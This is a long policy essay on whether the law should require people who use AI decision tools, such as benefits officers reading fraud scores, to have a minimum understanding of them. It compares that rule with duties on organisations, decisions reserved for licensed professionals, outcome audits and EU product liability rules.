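The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed the closest thing to a true minimum-understanding rule, though only for weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it calls for a treaty banning such weapons if their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Some weapons would be banned because of their design, for instance if machine learning could change how they behave after launch. Others would be lawful in general but not for a commander who could not foresee what they would do where she meant to use them, and the ICRC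 calls such use "tantamount to blind firing".

The ICRC also specifies what the user has to understand:

- how the weapon's sensors work, including whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures affect them
- the target profile, which is the pattern (a shape or a heat signature, for example) that triggers a strike
- the likely effects in the circumstances of use, including the risk of error or malfunction

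On this view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing which civilian objects might also trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack, even if it hits only tanks. The user needs to be able to predict the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, but the ICRC does not propose an exam for users. Its paper also leaves out AI that only advises human decision-makers. That matters for any comparison with benefits work, because a benefits officer can read the claimant's file before refusing a claim, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not know who or what it will strike.

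### Errors that an untrained overseer cannot see

The critics of the Article 4 amendment rely mainly on an argument about errors. Lawmakers put a person beside an AI system so that she will catch its mistakes. If she cannot check the output directly, she can recognize mistakes only by knowing where the system tends to go wrong. Without that knowledge, she cannot do the job the law gives her.

Research on oversight supports the idea of a minimum level of understanding. Sterz and colleagues name knowledge as one of four conditions for effective oversight, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats all four as necessary. If all four are necessary, an officer who does not know the system's limits will fail at oversight, even if she is conscientious and has full authority to override it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer must understand the consequences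 of her own interventions. Rudin points out that COMPAS, a score used in courts, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it themselves, but many may not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the crime's seriousness may not weigh it separately.

The benefits officer could make a similar mistake with numbers. Suppose she takes a score of 82 to mean an 82% chance of fraud, when only 22 or 23 of every hundred claimants with such scores are fraudulent, as in the rough estimate for the DWP's model. She then finds an irregular payslip, of a kind twice as common among fraudsters as among honest claimants. Starting from 82%, she should put the chance of fraud at about 90%, but starting from the true rate, she should put it at about 37%. Misreading the score therefore leads her to refuse a claim when she would otherwise have telephoned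 the employer, even though she read the file just as carefully.

The argument is weaker where the operator can check the output, as the DWP's real employee can. Sometimes the operator lacks knowledge of the subject rather than of AI. *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (European Disability Forum, 2026) describes a hypothetical official who relies too heavily on an AI recommendation about disability benefits. She lacks experience in disability support and does not feel confident questioning the system. Six months in a disability team would help her more than a course on machine learning. A rule based on this argument should therefore test knowledge of the subject as well as of the system, and should concentrate on decisions that are hard to check. The argument shows only that people need this knowledge, and how many more errors they catch once they have it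 is an empirical question.

### Answering for a decision

Suppose the agency stops a claimant's payments and she loses her flat. Somebody should be answerable for that, and the AI system cannot be, which seems to leave the officer who signed the decision. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on responsibility in human oversight, a person is typically morally responsible for an outcome only if her actions caused it and she sufficiently understood the context of the decision. An officer who could not assess the grounds for the score does not meet the second condition, so blaming her would be unfair. But if nobody blames her, her signature means very little. Advocates conclude that the law should let people sign such decisions only if they understand enough to answer for them.

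In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) link the assumption that accountability requires understanding to the criminal-law concept of *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. They doubt that the assumption fits AI agents but do not dispute its value for humans. The ICRC similarly holds that commanders remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful and cannot pass that judgement to a machine.

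The agency could answer for the decision instead, by paying compensation and correcting its procedures, and for many claimants that is what counts. The argument therefore supports an individual minimum only if it also matters that the particular person who decided can be called to account. One practical reason to think it does is that if not understanding a system excuses an officer, she has an incentive not to learn about it. A minimum-understanding rule removes the excuse by treating reliance without the required knowledge as the fault. Similarly, a driver who never learned the road signs cannot use that ignorance as a defence.

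The same rule could protect the officer. *Don't blame me* warns that organisations may use overseers as scapegoats for failures they could not have prevented. If the law required training, an untrained officer could refuse to act on the scores, and could point to the agency's breach if something went wrong. However, the paper also suggests that an overseer's limited understanding may matter less where her main role is to improve performance rather than to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

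### Reasons for the person affected

A claimant who loses her benefit needs to know why, partly so that she can contest the decision. Suppose the officer tells her that a newly opened bank account raised her score, and she replies that she opened it after leaving a violent partner. An officer who understands the system can work out whether that fact undermines the score or whether other data still justified suspicion. An officer who is just reading the explanation off a screen can only repeat it. If an agency owes people reasons they can argue with, and only someone who understands those reasons can argue about them, then the agency owes the claimant someone who understands the system.

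European law already gives claimants and borrowers some rights to an explanation, as the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment shows. Trade unions want more for workers. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation is asking for a right to challenge and overturn automated decisions, and for clear information on the logic of AI systems used at work. But Rudin pointed out in 2018 that it was unclear whether European law required an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. An official who understood the system might notice when an explanation was none of these.

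It is less clear that this person has to be the officer. An agency could employ a few specialists to explain scores to claimants who ask, and leave its officers untrained. But the specialist would explain why the model produced a score of 82, while the claimant wants to know why the officer acted on it. If the officer acted on the score only because the model produced it, no specialist can supply a better reason afterwards.

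Even specialists may be able to explain little about how the most complex models work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credibly verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's parameters are public. So a legal minimum cannot sensibly require full knowledge of how such a model works. It could require the operator to know how the model performs and what information it received, or it could bar such models from decisions for which people are entitled to reasons.

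### Why employers may train too little

Training costs the organisation money, and the benefits go largely to other people. Suppose a course costs an agency €300 a year for each officer and prevents ten wrongful refusals, each of which would have cost a claimant €100 in late fees and borrowing. The course saves claimants €1,000, so it is worth having. But if only two of the ten would have appealed, and each appeal would have cost the agency €50, the agency spends €300 to save €100, and a finance director who considered only her own budget would cancel the course.

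Rudin makes a similar point about the companies that sell models. She calculates that if clerks get 1% of the entries wrong on a 130-entry form, more than half of forms will contain at least one mistake. (The figure is about 73% if the mistakes are independent.) A prisoner could serve years too long because of such a mistake, while the company that designed the score based on the form would lose nothing. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She recommends simpler models, but an employer deciding how much to spend on training has the same incentives.

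The European Parliament and Council were more hopeful when they called AI literacy a strategic priority, and it probably will be one for some organisations. A lender whose staff misread credit scores turns away good customers and loses the interest they would have paid. But a benefits claimant cannot take her claim to a competing agency, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that software misjudged her.

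Underinvestment in training does not by itself justify a legal minimum of understanding, because making organisations pay for the harm would correct the same incentive. Advocates of a minimum must also argue that the people harmed will seldom discover the error, prove it and sue. That seems plausible for decisions about benefits and recruitment, but less so for surgery, where the injury is usually visible and patients have lawyers.

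### Ways to design the rule

The lightest version would require everyone who makes high-stakes decisions with AI to take a general course. A certificate could remain valid when its holder changed jobs, but it would not cover the particular system she used. A test on that system would, and examiners could base it on the instructions for use that providers of high-risk systems will have to supply.

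Neither of these shows whether a person can use what she knows. To show that, she has to work through cases in which the examiners have planted errors, since in live work nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes similar studies, in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. The paper proposes these studies to check whether oversight complies with the AI Act, but an examiner could use the same method to qualify individuals.

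A certificate could also expire, either after a fixed time or when the provider changes the model. Finally, the law could require a check before each serious decision. The software might require the officer to record her own view before seeing the score, and then to name the evidence that supports a refusal. This is the only version that applies when the decision is made, but a tired officer could learn to click through the prompts without thinking.

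Existing licences usually combine several of these elements. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) observes that human operators of critical systems tend to qualify by passing tests and accumulating hours of experience, and that their fitness for duty is then monitored. Drivers start with a learner's permit, must pass a written and a practical exam, and can lose their licence for poor performance.

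### A worked design for the benefits officer

Suppose the officer who sees the score of 82 works in a country that requires a certificate before anyone may use such scores to refuse benefits. The figures below are invented, but they show what legislators would have to decide.

She first takes a written test on her agency's own system. The questions cover what a score of 82 means, how many of every hundred people with that score turn out to have committed fraud, and for which age groups the score is less reliable. They also cover which facts the model never receives, how to override the score, and whom to tell if the system seems to be malfunctioning. She must answer four-fifths of the questions correctly, including all those on error rates and overriding the score.

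She then decides 60 old files in which later investigation has established whether the claimant was honest. The score was right in 40 of them and wrong in 20, with ten high scores for honest claimants and ten low scores for fraudulent ones. To pass, she has to decide correctly in at least 36 of the 40 files with right scores and at least 15 of the 20 with wrong ones. An officer who followed every score would fail because she would decide all 20 files with wrong scores incorrectly, and one who went against every score would fail because she would decide the other 40 incorrectly.

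Twenty planted errors are enough to separate good officers from poor ones, but not to rank them finely. An officer who catches 90% of wrong scores in the long run would catch at least 15 of the 20 about 99 times in a hundred, while one who catches 60% would do so about one time in eight. A second attempt would raise her chance to nearly one in four, so the law would have to limit resits and require fresh files each time.

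Neither the agency nor the provider should mark the test, because the agency needs to fill its desks and the provider wants to sell its product, which gives both a reason to pass people. An examiner accredited by the national regulator could write the test and choose the files. The certificate would last a year or until the provider retrained the model, whichever came first.

An officer who fails could keep her job, but the software would hide the scores from her, and she would decide claims from the file alone, much as the DWP's employee does now. She could resit after a month of supervised practice. If the agency let her use the scores without a certificate, it would pay the fine, and the claimant could have someone qualified decide the claim again.

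The practical exam does not show why an officer passed. She may know the model's weaknesses, or she may read payslips so well that she hardly needs its score. Advocates who care mainly about errors will not mind which it is, but those who think the claimant is entitled to reasons will give more weight to the written exam.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Understanding comes in degrees, so critics can fairly ask why an officer who catches 15 wrong scores may use the system while a colleague who catches 14 may not. Luck alone could separate them, because an officer who catches exactly three-quarters of wrong scores in the long run would still fall short of 15 in about 38% of attempts.

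Advocates reply that the law draws lines like this all the time. A learner driver can fail the test by one mark, yet few people think that is a reason to let everyone drive. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that almost one American job in four requires an occupational licence, although it finds little promise in certification as a way to make AI developers more responsible. Under a vaguer standard, someone still has to draw the line. The AI Act will require overseers to have the "necessary competence" but sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator or a court will have to decide how much was necessary, probably after somebody has been harmed.

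The comparison with driving is imperfect, though, because most cars work similarly enough for one test to cover nearly all of them, and their controls do not change overnight. AI systems differ widely, and a provider can retrain one within days. Aviation is a closer comparison, because pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft. Whether the law may set a pass mark is a separate question from whether such tests measure what matters for safety.

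A pass mark can also have a reason behind it. Suppose experienced officers decide 48 of the same 60 files correctly without seeing any scores. An officer who gets fewer than 48 right with the scores would probably do better without them, so the examiners can treat 48 as the minimum. The design above requires at least 51. Reasonable people could argue for 50 or 53, but hardly for 40. This method works only where somebody eventually learns the right answer. A recruiter never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have performed, so the examiners would have no such minimum for her, and the charge of arbitrariness would be much harder to answer.

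## The case for duties on organisations and limits on what may be delegated

A benefits agency could put every officer through the exam described above and still give them four minutes a file, a screen that makes the override button hard to find and a monthly target for refusals. Critics of an individual minimum think oversight usually fails for reasons like these. The agency chose the software, set the caseload and wrote the targets, so they think the law should bind the agency. Some lawmakers go further and reserve certain decisions for qualified people, regardless of how well those people understand AI.

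### What 41 policies expected of the human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee algorithms in government. They included laws and bills, official guidance, two American court rulings, and manuals for risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that a person must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defined it precisely, though they suggested that the person should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

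Green then compared these hopes with research on how people use algorithms. A restriction on solely automated decisions does little in courts or child protection, where a person usually makes the final decision already, and an agency can escape it by adding a nominal reviewer. People in those settings commonly have discretion too, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges frequently detained people whose risk scores supported release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

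Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions, or made them trust wrong ones more. Most of these experiments concerned explanations and transparency, which differ from knowing how often and where a system errs. But Green adds that automation bias has persisted after training.

Human review sometimes helps. Green notes that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. In Michigan, the unemployment agency's MIDAS software accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% where an employee had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. At face value, though, human review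 prevented many false accusations, but nearly half of the accusations made after review were still wrong.

### How human oversight can excuse a bad tool

Green's second argument is that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they should reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, the score that Rudin criticises, provided that they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. If the score is allowed to change sentences, the Supreme Court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, and relying on judicial discretion let the court avoid that question.

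When an organisation promises human oversight of a system, the people overseeing it also tend to take the blame for its errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three technology companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the police investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that these two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

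Crootof and colleagues find the same pattern in aviation and at sea. When two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found that the company had misled the regulator about its automated flight-control system, and that pilots' training materials therefore lacked adequate information about it. The pilots did not understand the system well enough, but they could not have learned what Boeing had left out. After a collision killed ten sailors on the USS John McCain in 2017, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting other destroyers with a modified version of the navigation system that had confused his crew.

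*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control and warns lawmakers against scapegoating. Requiring each person to have a minimum understanding of the system might even make scapegoating easier. Advocates of this requirement expect it to protect untrained officers, who could refuse to act on the system's scores. It would do less for a trained officer with an impossible caseload, because her certificate would help the agency argue that she should have known better.

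### Written justification and public approval

Green would make a government agency get permission before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would fail immediately because they violate fundamental rights. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has proved accurate and fair in tests on the specific task, and if its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny.

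Green would let an algorithm decide largely or entirely on its own when the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy. Green would have people decide without the algorithm when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Parts of this test no longer fit as well as they did in 2021. The demand for open training data would now exclude most commercial language models. Green also assumed that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. That is much less true of a language model, which can read a claimant's letter about leaving a violent partner and ask sensible questions about it. The case for human judgement now depends more on who should answer for the decision than on what software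 can take into account.

If people will work with the algorithm, the report must also contain evidence that the combination works. Developers would test it first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor its staff after launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body would review the report and could reject it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council must discuss their reports at a public meeting before it decides. State and federal agencies could use notice-and-comment, in which regulators publish a proposed rule and respond to the public's comments.

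The laboratory trial would resemble the practical exam for the benefits officer, except that it would test the whole arrangement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hundred officers each decide the same 60 old files, and half of them see the fraud scores. Officers without scores decide 48 files correctly on average, and officers with scores decide 46 correctly. Green's rule would then bar all officers from using the scores, which would protect claimants from a tool that most officers misuse. But ten of the fifty officers who saw the scores may have done well enough to pass the individual exam, some by luck and others because they use the tool well. An individual minimum would let those ten use it, and their claimants might be better off.

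Public approval is a less certain safeguard than the trial. People suspected of benefit fraud are few and unpopular, so a council might approve a tool that treats them badly. Green designed his proposal for public bodies, and private employers and insurers have no council to approve their tools. A legislature could still require a private firm to write the report and run the trial, and could let a regulator refuse permission to use the tool.

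### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers seldom say what they want a human reviewer to achieve. Adding a reviewer to a machine can combine the faults of both as easily as their strengths, because she may slow the machine down and add her own biases. But policymakers tend to assume they will get the consistency of a machine and the flexibility of a person.

They list nine roles for the human: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, being accountable for the outcome, slowing the process down, preserving her own job, helping others use the system, or merely showing that somebody has done something about the risk. These roles require different abilities. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who gives reasons needs some insight into how the system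 reached its answer but not the power to change it. Someone whose real function is to absorb blame may only need to be present.

This complicates the idea of a single minimum, because a law that set one level of understanding for everyone would require too little of some people and too much of others. An officer who corrects fraud scores needs to know how often they are wrong and for whom. A colleague who explains refusals to claimants needs to know what raised each score. A clerk whose only job is to stop software from filing a thousand false claims an hour doesn't need to know anything about the model.

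Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the person and the machine together, as American railway law already does. Designers of systems that stop a train automatically must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and use no more than seven colours on the display. Other rules cover training and fatigue. The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when instruments showed an open valve as closed. Certain applicants for permission to build a reactor must now submit a control room design based on current research into how people work with machines.

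Such rules are detailed and expensive, and in these industries an accident is usually easy to recognise. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that similar rules to protect dignity or fairness will be harder to write, because regulators have no agreed way to measure either.

They also criticised the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Article 26 of the final Act partly fills that gap by requiring deployers to find competent overseers. But the provider still designs the overseer's screen while the deployer sets the caseload, and the Act does not clearly require either to test that screen under that caseload.

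### Understanding as one condition among four

Sterz and colleagues name causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions as the four conditions of effective oversight. A minimum-understanding rule addresses only epistemic access, meaning access to the relevant knowledge, and training alone doesn't provide that, because the officer also needs the right documents. Sterz and colleagues group the factors that help or hinder oversight under the system's technical design, the individual, and her working environment. An employer controls most of that environment and influences the design through what it buys.

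Suppose an officer knows enough to recognise a wrong score in 60% of files, has time to look properly at 50% of them, and feels free to overrule the score in 80%. If these are independent, she corrects 24% of wrong scores (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Perfect knowledge alone would raise that to 40%, enough time for every file alone would raise it to 48%, and both together would raise it to 80%. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 16 percentage points when she has time for half the files and 32 when she has time for all of them, so an agency that wants its training to improve decisions should look at the caseload first.

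Formal authority to overrule a system can also have little effect in practice. Many American states require doctors to consult software that scores patients' risk before prescribing opioids. The company behind the NarxCare score insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even if she has been trained on the score's known flaws. Crootof and colleagues expect this risk to discourage her from correcting the tool's mistakes.

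Intentions are even harder to regulate. An officer may know that a score is unreliable and follow it anyway because her promotion depends on refusals. Johann Laux, Baum's co-author on the causal taxonomy, proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that people can have good reason to trust a government because distrust is built into its institutions, for example through regular elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

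In the benefits agency, this might mean that two officers must agree before a payment stops, and that reviewers serve for a fixed term and record their reasons for following a score. Laux applies the principles both to people who influence the decision and to those who review it afterwards. The agency would still need competent officers, but one incompetent or compromised officer could do less damage.

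### Decisions reserved for qualified people

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review treatment requests, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

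SB 1120 is a minimum-competence rule, but the competence it requires is medical. The physician need not know anything about the software, which is reasonable if she can read the records and judge the request herself. The rule does not stop software from approving a request. Under a similar law, a benefits agency could pay claims automatically but would need a qualified officer to refuse one. However, a physician can sign denials as quickly as the software drafts them. SB 1120 tries to prevent this by specifying what she must consider, but an inspector would have to check how long she spent on each case and how often she disagreed with the software to find out whether she complied.

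An Illinois law signed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, however well they understand the system, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law applies to those who offer therapy and does not penalise a person in distress who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

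Washington State followed in 2026 with a law that will require physicians to review certain algorithmic decisions, according to Just Tech's overview of American legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. The overview describes such provisions as pivotal for unions and labour advocates because they protect workers against job loss. Crootof and colleagues call a reviewer's role in protecting jobs the "warm body" role, and point out that people often present it as error correction. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a law with that aim may keep a reviewer in place even if the reviewer makes the decisions worse.

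How long these limits should last as AI improves depends on why legislators adopted them. If California reserves denials for physicians because software makes medical mistakes, the case for doing so weakens as the software gets better. But evidence about accuracy isn't enough to decide whether Illinois should keep reserving therapy for humans if the purpose is to give a person in distress another person to talk to.

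### The person at the end of the chain

Organisations act through people, so a duty on the agency still depends on an officer who can tell a bad score from a good one. Green partly agrees. He would keep some accountability for operators, but reduce it if the agency should not have been using the algorithm at all or if nobody could reasonably have overseen it. Crootof and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators consider requiring certain levels of expertise, experience or training. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if she is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to intervene.

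The two camps therefore disagree mainly about who breaks the law when the officer is not competent, and less about whether she should be. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, it is the organisation. That suits an agency that can train its staff, move them to other work or stop using the tool, but it suits a court less well. *Judges-in-the-loop* observes that courts may ask the judges who use a high-risk system to oversee it too. Because judges are independent, a court's administrators may have little power to make a judge attend a course or to correct her for following a score too readily. For this kind of double role, Baum and Laux propose adding layers of oversight, in which other people review patterns across many decisions and check compliance with the law.

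An average can also hide weak officers. An agency's officers might catch 80% of wrong scores overall while one of them catches only 40%, and the average doesn't help a claimant whose file reaches that officer. A conscientious agency would monitor each officer's decisions and retrain or reassign the weakest. It would then be setting its own minimum standard for individuals, fitted to its own system and cheaper than a state exam. But the agency would also be assessing its own staff, a conflict of interest that the exam described earlier avoids. A regulator could reduce this conflict by making the agency justify the level it sets and by auditing the results.

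Duties on employers don't help people who use AI on their own account. If a doctor is in sole practice, any duty on the organisation falls on her. A woman who asks a chatbot about her chest pain has no employer to train her, limit her workload or test the system, and the only organisation involved is the chatbot's provider. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, which would put more of the cost of bad advice on people who could have made the system safer.

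## The case for regulating results instead of users' understanding

Shifting liability away from the individual user is part of a broader view that the law should address whether an AI system works and who pays when it fails, and leave users' understanding to the organisation. A benefits agency could train its officers, hide the scores from them, buy a better model or give up the software, and it would be legally accountable for how many honest people it refused and how much fraud it missed. An agency that had to pay for wrongful refusals would train its officers if that were the cheapest way to avoid them.

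### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this view in 2019 using examples from medicine. He was answering people who wanted doctors to avoid opaque machine learning, even if the alternatives were less accurate, because experts should be able to justify their recommendations. London replied that doctors often cannot do so now. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it works.

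London argues that an explanation deserves trust when it rests on good knowledge of causes. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the relevant forces well. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not. London concludes that in such a field a trial is better evidence than an explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it will lead to some patients' deaths.

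London also discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London thinks they drew the wrong lesson. The network was right about who would die under the usual care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed that care. Regulators should therefore approve a system for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

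But the pneumonia case also shows that a doctor has to know what the score predicts and for whom, even if she can ignore how the network calculates it. If she thinks the score measures how ill a patient is, she may send an asthmatic home. London's argument is a much stronger objection to requiring anyone to explain a model's workings than to requiring users to know a system's purpose, error rates and limits.

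Medicine itself requires that kind of knowledge. Nobody is sure why lithium works, but a doctor who prescribes it must know that the effective dose is close to the toxic one and that patients need regular blood tests. The law also requires a prescription from a qualified professional. So the system London admires combines drug trials with a minimum standard for prescribers. Anyone who takes medicine as the model for AI has to explain why AI should need the trials but no minimum standard for its users.

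### Where AI differs from a drug

The comparison works best for tools like software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, because the task is narrow, there are many cases, and specialists can establish the right answer. It works less well for the fraud score.

Patients in clinics differ from patients in trials, as London acknowledges, but human bodies change slowly, whereas benefit claimants change with the economy and fraudsters adapt. Suppose 750 of every 10,000 requests are fraudulent and the model flags 1,000. On the earlier estimate that 22 or 23 of every hundred flags are right, about 225 flags are correct and 775 fall on honest people. If fraud then falls to 250 requests in every 10,000, and the model still flags the same share of fraudulent requests and the same share of honest ones, it flags 75 fraudulent requests and about 817 honest ones. Only about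 eight flags in a hundred are then right, so an officer who relies on the original trial will trust the same software far too much.

Software often changes too. A lithium tablet bought today contains the same substance as the tablets in the old trials, but a provider can replace an AI model before its trial is published. Regulators could demand a new trial after every substantial change, which would delay improvements as well as mistakes. They could also approve a plan for future changes, as the FDA can now do for AI medical devices, but then they would have to judge changes that nobody has made yet.

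The claimant's right to reasons is harder to fit into the comparison with medicine. A patient agrees to take lithium and usually cares more about getting well than about why the drug works, whereas a claimant did not agree to a fraud score. Telling her that the agency's refusals are right 95% of the time does not answer her, because she wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%, and better trials cannot settle that. Even within medicine, opinion depends on whether a human makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

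### Testing before use and auditing afterwards

London wants developers to test a system on data from several settings and look for conditions in which it fails. A trial should compare the system with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients before it enters routine use, and audits should continue afterwards. American law already relies on evidence of this kind for some clinical software whose recommendations doctors cannot review for themselves.

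A benefits agency could work the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that it passes a trial and the law then allows no more than 5% of its refusals to be wrong. Each quarter an independent auditor reinvestigates 400 refusals, chosen at random from 8,000. If 29 or more turn out to be wrong, the agency fails the audit and must stop using the scores until it has fixed the problem. An agency with a true error rate of 5% would fail about 3 audits in 100 through bad luck, while one with a rate of 10% would fail about 98 in 100.

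The auditor would also have to sample approved claims, since otherwise an agency could comply by paying everybody. She would not need to ask what officers knew about AI, because the audit would count officers' mistakes regardless of their qualifications. An officer who had never taken a course but telephoned every employer might do better than an expert with four minutes per file.

Unlike the individual exam described earlier, the audit measures real decisions under real working conditions, but its results come late. By the time the auditor reports that the error rate has reached 10%, the agency has wrongly refused 800 people that quarter, twice as many as the law allows. Like the exam, the audit works only where somebody can find out the right answer, which rules out most recruitment.

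### Liability for defective AI products

Liability gives an organisation a reason to prevent harm in whatever way works. The EU has just extended liability to AI. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under a 1985 directive.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product and an AI provider as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the provider was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

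Much of the directive stops providers from passing the burden to users. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a provider cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable fault in the manual. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as by someone who loses concentration. A company that sells diagnostic software to overworked hospitals therefore has a reason to design it for tired doctors. If a doctor misses the software's mistake, her failure does not reduce what the provider owes the patient, although national law may let the provider recover some of the money from the hospital.

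The rule is different when the injured person was also the user. A court may reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. The woman who asked a chatbot about her chest pain might hear that she should have known better than to trust it. Another difficulty for her is that the directive does not count information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether bad medical advice from a chatbot is a defect in software or merely false information.

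The directive handles software updates better than the drug comparison suggests. A provider remains liable for defects that an update introduces, or that arise as the system learns, as long as the software stays under the provider's control. If continuous learning substantially changes a system, the law treats it as newly placed on the market.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone. A person whose benefits stop because of a wrong score, or who loses a job offer, will usually have no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes. The directive would make a company that sells an agent under its own brand pay for injuries,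 but not for lost money. The EU's strongest liability rule therefore suits medical devices and vehicles, but does little for people harmed in welfare, recruitment or lending.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. Such claims can cover financial loss or discrimination in many countries, so the proposal might have filled part of the gap.

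The proposed directive would probably not have helped the benefits claimant. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave organisations an incentive to say they had a "human in the loop". The claimant's case might have fallen outside the directive because an officer looked at the score of 82 before refusing the payment, whether or not she understood the score.

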